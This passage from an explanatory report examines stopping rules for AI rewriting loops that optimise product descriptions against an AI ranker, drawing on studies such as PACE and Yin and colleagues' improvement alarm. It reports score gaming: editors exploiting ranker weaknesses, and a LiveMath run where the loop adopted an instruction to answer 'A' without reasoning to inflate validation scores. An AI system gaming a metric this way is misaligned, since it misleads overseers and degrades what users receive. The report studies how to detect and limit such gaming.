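The closest evidence in the survey comes from one website that edited some of its pages to attract AI systems. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to pages without the edits had already risen 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. A controlled analysis estimated that the edits multiplied visits by 1.82. A more cautious test gave a p-value of 0.16, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The study compares periods before and after the edits and does not follow pages through successive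 versions.

Live engines are hard to test because the sources they cite change even when the pages don't. In one study that Martinez reviews, researchers put the same questions to four engines over 45 days. When they compared two answers to the same question, only about 34 to 42 per cent of all the sources cited appeared in both, and answers from the same day differed about as much as answers from different days. In one configuration, ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8 per cent of repetitions, so no edit to a page could have affected those answers.

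Small changes would therefore take many queries to detect. Suppose an engine cites the toaster article in half of its answers, and a new version lowers that to 47 per cent, a drop equal to the average loss in SAGEO Arena. If the answers are independent, the shop needs about 2,200 answers per version for the difference to be twice its standard error. Testing an original and five revisions would take more than 13,000 answers. The shop would also have to test the versions at the same time. Otherwise, changes to the engine and to rival pages could look like effects of the rewriting.

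## Rules for when to stop

Few shops can collect thousands of live answers for every version, so most must use weaker evidence to decide when to stop rewriting, which version to publish, and how much better they estimate it is than the original. Many loops use one score for all three decisions. They stop when the score stops rising, return the version with the highest score, and report that score as the gain.

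The decisions are worth separating because mistakes in them have different consequences. If the shop has saved every version, ending the loop late wastes only queries. Publishing the wrong version can lose customers. Overestimating the gain can lead the shop to pay for the same rewriting on forty other products.

| What happens | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The ranker's score falls | Keep-best, or rejecting edits that lower the score | Running more rounds and keeping the last version |
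| The winner's score was partly luck | Scoring the leading versions again on new requests | Keep-best with the original scores |
| The score rises but the text gets no better for readers | A held-out judge, preferably human | More scoring by the same ranker |

### Why waiting for the score to flatten isn't enough

A common stopping rule ends the loop after a set number of rounds without a new best score. In the invented toaster example at the start of this report, round 4 had the highest single score, so a rule that allows two rounds without a new best would stop the loop after round 6, although shoppers' ratings had stopped rising after round 2.

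Stopping when the score flattens works well enough if the editor has run out of useful changes. But if the score is rising because the editor is exploiting the ranker's weaknesses, it won't flatten until the editor runs out of weaknesses to exploit, so the loop keeps running the whole time the description is getting worse. A ranker with more weaknesses also keeps the loop running for longer, when the shop needs it to stop sooner.

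Luck also affects when the loop stops. If ten versions are equally good and the shop scores each once, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of setting a record. A new record resets the count, so the loop runs for more useless rounds. A very lucky score in round 1 can hide several rounds of real improvement and end the loop too soon.

### Testing an edit before accepting it

Keeping an edit whenever the score goes up is less cautious than it looks, because a loop applies this rule every round, often to the same small set of requests. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whichever ones look significant.

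PACE replaces the rule with a stricter test. The program runs the old and new versions on the same items and ignores any item on which they do equally well. It starts with an imaginary stake of $E = 1$, and on each remaining item it bets half the stake that the new version will win:

$$E \leftarrow E\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\bigr), \qquad \lambda = 0.5,$$

where $w$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A win therefore multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better than the old one, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The program accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first.

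For the toaster, the items are shopping requests. An edit passes if it moves the toaster up on eight requests and down on none, because $1.5^8$ is about 25.6. An edit with one loss needs ten wins to pass, and an edit with three losses needs thirteen.

ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, using a loop that edited their instructions for solving maths problems. When no real improvement was available, the ordinary rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100 per cent brought no gain on new problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost no edits, and accuracy did not change. When the researcher planted one harmful instruction that the loop could remove, PACE accepted the removal and no other edits in all five runs. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of items did equally well in that experiment.

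The 5 per cent limit applies to each edit separately, so a run that tries 100 useless edits could accept five of them on average. PACE can also reject good edits. Each bet is half the stake, so the stake tends to shrink unless the new version wins at least 63 per cent of the items on which the two versions get different results. An edit that wins 60 per cent of them is a real improvement, but in a test on fifty requests PACE would reject it more often than not.

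PACE makes the surviving version more trustworthy, but it doesn't include a rule for when the shop should end the loop. If the program rejects four edits in a row, the editor may be unable to improve the text further, or it may just have been unlucky four times.

### An alarm for the end of improvement

Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) designed a test for this situation that uses the results of rejected edits as well as accepted ones. Their paper, *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, covers loops that edit an agent's prompts or written skills and check each proposal on a fixed set of validation questions.

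The test starts by assuming that each proposal still brings an expected gain of at least $\varepsilon$, which they set at 1 percentage point, and collects evidence against that assumption. It again uses an imaginary stake, this time betting against improvement. Let $X$ be +1 if the proposal corrects an answer, −1 if it spoils one, and 0 if nothing changes. Each question multiplies the stake by

$$1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X).$$

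With the largest bet allowed, $\lambda = 0.5$, a spoiled answer multiplies the stake by 1.505, a corrected one by 0.505, and an unchanged one by 1.005.

A few good early rounds would shrink this stake so much that the stake would take a long time to recover once improvement stopped. The program therefore opens a new stake every round and keeps the old ones running. It raises an alarm and ends the loop when any stake reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 when $\delta = 0.05$.

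The largest stake at that point also indicates which version to return. A stake opened too early lost money on the good rounds, and one opened too late missed some of the evidence. The round in which the largest stake opened is therefore a reasonable estimate of when improvement ended. If that was round 2, the program returns the version from round 1.

Setting $\delta = 0.05$ guarantees that, as long as worthwhile improvement continues, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$, or 20 rounds. This does not limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to 5 per cent, and a loop with a limit of 40 rounds could easily stop too early.

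The table shows the main results, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last two columns give accuracy on questions that the loop never used.

| Benchmark | Rounds allowed | Alarm | Version returned | Tokens saved | Accuracy of returned version | Accuracy after full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 40 | Round 4 | Round 1 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 40 | Round 4 | Round 1 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
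| OfficeQA | 16 | Round 8 | Round 4 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. Early stopping may still slightly reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the version it returned scored 0.8 to 1.6 points lower than the full run's choice with each of three models. In a repeat with half as many validation questions, the early-stopped version scored 0.4 points higher. For most purposes, a loss of about a point would be worth accepting to use a tenth of the computation.

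The test didn't stop every loop. On SpreadsheetBench, the program gave no warning as validation accuracy rose from 37.5 to 70 per cent over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11.

### The LiveMath run

On LiveMath, another maths benchmark, the loop improved early and then stalled. The test triggered at round 8 and returned the version from round 1. When the researchers let the loop continue, it accepted a new instruction in round 16 for the model to answer "A" without any reasoning. The validation score jumped because "A" was the right answer unusually often.

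Keep-best would have returned that version, since it had the highest score. Stopping at a plateau might have avoided it, but only if the rule allowed few enough rounds without improvement to end the run during the stall.

Yin and colleagues point out that their test doesn't detect cheating. It stopped the run because improvement had already ended, and the bad instruction came later. If the editor had found that instruction in round 3, the test would have counted every extra correct answer as progress, the stakes would have shrunk, and the loop would have kept the instruction and continued. Because the test measures improvement on the validation score, it protects the target only when the real gains come first and a clear stall separates them from gains made by cheating.

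### What the alarm needs

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the results for different questions are independent once the proposal is fixed. Shopping requests may break this assumption. If ten of the shop's fifty requests mention thick bread, one edit to the stated slot width could change the toaster's rank on all ten, and the program would count one piece of evidence ten times. The method for choosing which version to return also assumes that improvement does not resume once it has stopped.

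The test needs a lot of questions too. If a proposal changes no answers at all, a stake with $\lambda = 0.5$ needs about

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n\,\log(1 + \lambda\varepsilon)}$$

rounds to reach the alarm, where $n$ is the number of questions. That is 3 rounds with 200 questions, but 12 with the toaster shop's fifty requests.

Random changes delay the alarm much more. Suppose each proposal randomly moves the toaster up on 5 per cent of requests and down on another 5 per cent. Even with well-chosen bets, the alarm would then take about 30 rounds with 200 requests and about 120 rounds with 50. OfficeQA produced an alarm by round 8 with only 24 validation questions, so the later proposals there must have spoiled more answers than they corrected. A small shop could use the test to detect an editor that is doing damage, but not one that is merely making no progress.

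### Stopping sooner when the judge is less reliable

A stopping rule that protects the target needs some information about how far the target can differ from the score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for such a rule, for agents in small simulated worlds. It treats the score and the target as two directions in a space of possible behaviours, and assumes a known upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between them.

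At first, the agent can move straight in the direction that raises the score fastest. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, that also raises the target. Eventually the agent reaches the edge of what is possible and has to turn. For the toaster, this might happen when the description already includes every useful fact and only changes in emphasis and wording can still raise the score.

Suppose a step points at an angle $\varphi$ away from the score's direction. The score then rises in proportion to $\cos\varphi$. The target could lie up to $\theta$ further away on the other side, in which case it changes in proportion to $\cos(\varphi + \theta)$. That is negative once the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees, which happens when

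$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

The agent should therefore stop when the score's rise per unit of change falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum possible rate. This threshold is 17 per cent of the maximum for a limit $\theta$ of 10 degrees, 50 per cent for 30 degrees and 87 per cent for 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 simulations without the rule, and the target rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. With the rule and a correct limit, this never happened. But the agents lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the possible reward, depending on the type of world, because the rule stops as soon as any target within the limit would start to fall, even if most would still be rising. If the true angle is larger than the limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

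A shop can't apply this formula in a rewriting loop, because nobody knows the angle between a ranker's preferences and shoppers' preferences, or how to measure the distance between two descriptions on the right scale. The reasoning still gives the shop a sensible way to set $\varepsilon$ in a test like the one by Yin and colleagues. A gain of a tenth of a place might justify another round if the ranker has agreed closely with shoppers in the past, but the shop should require a larger gain if the ranker is untested.

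### Relying less on the highest score

The work on best-of-n sampling suggests another remedy, which is to choose the top-scoring text less often. Khalaf and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-n that picks text $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda S_j}},$$

where $S_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the size of a bet.)

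The HedgeTune method finds the best $\lambda$ using texts that have both a judge's score and a trusted score. It increases $\lambda$ until a higher judge's score no longer goes with higher true quality among the texts likely to be chosen. It can also set the number of samples for ordinary best-of-n. In a simulation with 60,000 texts, the judge misjudged only the top 5 per cent, but the tuned method still achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 samples to choose from.

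The toaster shop can apply HedgeTune's question to its own rewrites. In the invented run, shoppers' ratings and the averaged score rose together up to round 2. From round 2 to round 6, versions with higher scores had equal or lower ratings. The score was therefore useful for rejecting the original and the round 1 version, but not for choosing among the rest.

Random selection makes more sense for a chatbot that gives thousands of answers than for a shop that publishes one description, because the shop depends on a single draw. The calibration also needs many trusted ratings. A seller with 500 products could collect ratings for 20 of them, work out how many rounds or samples helped, and use that setting for the rest. The seller would have to repeat the calibration if the editor or the ranker changed.

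Huang and colleagues instead limit how far the selected text can stray from what the writing model would normally produce. They prove that their method, unlike best-of-n, doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows, and tests on maths problems supported this. But like best-of-n, it draws every sample from the same starting model, whereas a rewriting loop changes its starting text every round.

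Huang and colleagues also prove that any selection rule will, in some cases, fall short of the best achievable text by an amount proportional to the judge's typical error. A better rule can stop extra samples from doing harm, but it can't supply information missing from the judge's scores.

### Keeping a held-out judge held out

The shop could get that information from a held-out judge. But if it consults the judge every round and undoes any edit that lowers the judge's score, the judge is no longer held out. This is true even if the editor never sees the scores, because they still determine which edits are kept.

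*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers keep the correct answers secret, but each score reveals a little about them. With an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error in the best score grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

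Their solution is for the organiser to report a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and to round it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a margin of 5, a team can see at most about twenty improvements, however many entries it submits.

With this rule and a well-chosen margin, the error after $k$ submissions on $n$ test items is at most of the order of

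$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of submissions now matters very little, but a small shop is still severely limited by the number of items. Ten checks on fifty requests give a value of about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The shop can still apply the principle by consulting the held-out judge rarely and ignoring small gains.

The danger may be modest in practice. Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions to a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting, and their leaderboard closely matched the original. Their warning is also limited to adapting to a particular set of test items. If the held-out judge shares the ranker's weaknesses, as AI judges often do, consulting it less often won't remove those weaknesses.

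A shop that can choose between several AI judges should pick one whose verdicts add useful information to the ranker's. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) identify such judges using a small set of human-labelled examples. They call a judge a copy if its verdicts add nothing to those already collected, a complement if its verdicts help overall, and a specialist if its verdicts help only on certain kinds of example. They add judges one at a time and stop when the improvement on separate validation examples drops below a threshold.

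More judges didn't always help. On a collection of chatbot comparisons, the best single judge was right 62.6 per cent of the time and a panel of seven was right 61.9 per cent of the time. On a test of whether answers follow instructions, panels of well-chosen judges, averaging 3.5 members, reached 73.3 per cent, against 66.9 per cent for all seven. The toaster shop could run a small version of this test with a few dozen descriptions that shoppers have already compared. The test should include some late versions from earlier loops, because two judges can disagree usefully about ordinary listings and still both overrate the same optimised one.

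### One procedure for the toaster

The procedure below combines these ideas in a form that a small shop could run. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The numbers are invented and continue the earlier toaster run.

1. Save every version. The ranker scores each one on the usual fifty requests, and the editor sees only those scores.
2. After every two rounds, have the ranker score the two new versions and the original on 200 new requests, shuffling the ten listings each time. The new version with the higher average becomes the challenger.
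3. Take 100 requests and ask a held-out judge, for each one, whether the challenger or the current champion would serve that shopper better. The original is the first champion. The judge is a model from another developer, works in a new session, and sees the two descriptions in random order. The challenger becomes champion only if it wins at least 60 times.
4. End the loop after two checks in a row without a new champion.
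5. Score the champion and the original on 200 more new requests, and ask 100 shoppers which of the two they prefer. These shoppers have played no earlier part.

The threshold in step 3 is based on the expected noise. If the two descriptions were equally good, the challenger would win about 50 times, with a standard error of 5, so 60 wins is two standard errors above an even split.

| Check | Challenger | Places gained, single scoring | Places gained, 200 new requests | Wins against champion | Champion afterwards |
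|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 2 | Round 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 69 of 100 | Round 2 |
| After round 4 | Round 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 48 of 100 | Round 2 |
| After round 6 | Round 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 51 of 100 | Round 2 |

The loop ends after round 6, and the shop publishes the version from round 2. In the final test, that version gains 1.6 places, and 64 of the 100 shoppers prefer it to the original, with a margin of error of about 9. The shop should report these gains rather than the 2.4 places from round 4, which came from one lucky scoring of a description the shop didn't use.

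The editor continues from its latest version even after a failed check. Returning to the champion might produce better text, but the held-out judge would then influence the edits, giving the shop more reason to distrust the judge's later verdicts.

Some shops might reasonably publish round 4 instead, because it ranks higher than round 2 and the held-out judge showed no clear preference. But round 4's 48 wins out of 100 are also compatible with a real loss, and shoppers in this invented run do like it slightly less. The choice depends on how much a fraction of a place in the ranking is worth in sales.

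### What the procedure costs and how it can fail

The loop itself takes 350 ranker queries (seven versions times fifty requests). The three checks take another 1,800, and the final scoring takes 400. With 300 queries to the held-out judge, the total is 2,850 model queries, about eight times as many as the loop alone. This total excludes the calls that write the edits and the 100 shoppers.

Most of that goes on rescoring, which the shop could reduce by stopping once the results are precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for model evaluations. It tests each item until the plausible range for its score is narrow enough, then moves on to the next. In nine trials, each with about 200 items and up to ten repeats, the program skipped 57 to 97 per cent of the planned tests and changed the overall score by at most 0.022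 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The shop would probably save less. On the same scale, the difference between 1.8 and 2.0 places is also about 0.022, so the shop would need a stricter standard to separate rounds 3 and 4. It could save more by dropping versions that are clearly behind after the first fifty new requests.

The procedure can stop too early. A challenger with a true win rate of 60 per cent will get fewer than 60 wins in 100 comparisons almost half the time, and two such challengers in a row will both fall short about one time in five. A loop that ends after round 6 will also miss a useful edit that would have appeared in round 9.

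A challenger that is no better than the champion can replace it by luck. This happens in about 3 per cent of checks between equally good texts, and at least once in about 8 per cent of runs with three such checks. The final test would usually show that there was no gain over the original.

Weaknesses shared by the ranker and the held-out judge are more serious. If both rate descriptions higher for repeating the search terms, every check could promote a worse version. The shoppers in the final test would then prefer the original, and the shop should publish it. If the shop wants to try again, it needs new shoppers, because showing the same ones one version after another until one wins would turn the final test into another round of selection.

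The ranker's scores also determine which versions the held-out judge compares. A description that shoppers would have loved but that gained only half a place in the ranking will never become a challenger. Replacing one of the challengers with a random earlier version would be an easy way to check whether this is happening.

### Why five rounds isn't a constant

The right number of rounds can vary a lot even when the method stays the same, so stopping after five, where the scores of Chen and colleagues levelled off, may not suit the shop. When Yin and colleagues ran tests on SearchQA, the alarm came at round 4 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, round 10 with GPT-5.6 Luna and round 12 with Qwen3-32B. The versions returned came from rounds 1, 2 and 8 respectively. In their tests on SpreadsheetBench, a limit of five rounds would have missed the later gains.

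The right number of rounds also depends on how much the editor changes in each round, how good the original was, and whether the editor is allowed to leave the text unchanged.

A maximum number of rounds is still a sensible way to limit spending. If the shop has to set one without testing, it should save every version and compare the last with an earlier one before publishing. For the rice-farming advice, a panel of AI judges chose a version within one round of the experts' favourite, so even an imperfect outside check can be better than a round limit taken from another study.

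### What the owner of a judge can learn

The marketplace can run the same loop against its own ranker to find out how much optimisation the ranker can withstand before sellers start to benefit from its mistakes. That limit is the point where shoppers' ratings stop following the score, which also shows the shop when to stop.

The texts from before and after that point help show the ranker's weaknesses. In the invented run, the marketplace would compare round 2 with round 4 and look for changes that raised the ranker's score but that shoppers didn't like. If the later description restates the likely search terms, the marketplace can collect more pairs like this and retrain the ranker on them. It should then run the loop again, preferably with several editors, because fixing one weakness may lead the editor to another.

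These curves can also help the marketplace choose between rankers. Two rankers may agree equally well with shoppers on ordinary listings, but shoppers' ratings might peak at round 2 of rewriting with one and round 8 with the other. The usual accuracy test wouldn't show this difference, and the second ranker would be much safer to use when thousands of sellers have rewriting programs.

The marketplace can slow sellers down by giving them less feedback, as Blum and Hardt propose for leaderboards with their Ladder method. It can withhold exact scores, but it can't easily hide the ranking, since shoppers have to see it. Sellers can also open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a seller had ten accounts, the marketplace would need about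 ten times as much data for the same accuracy.
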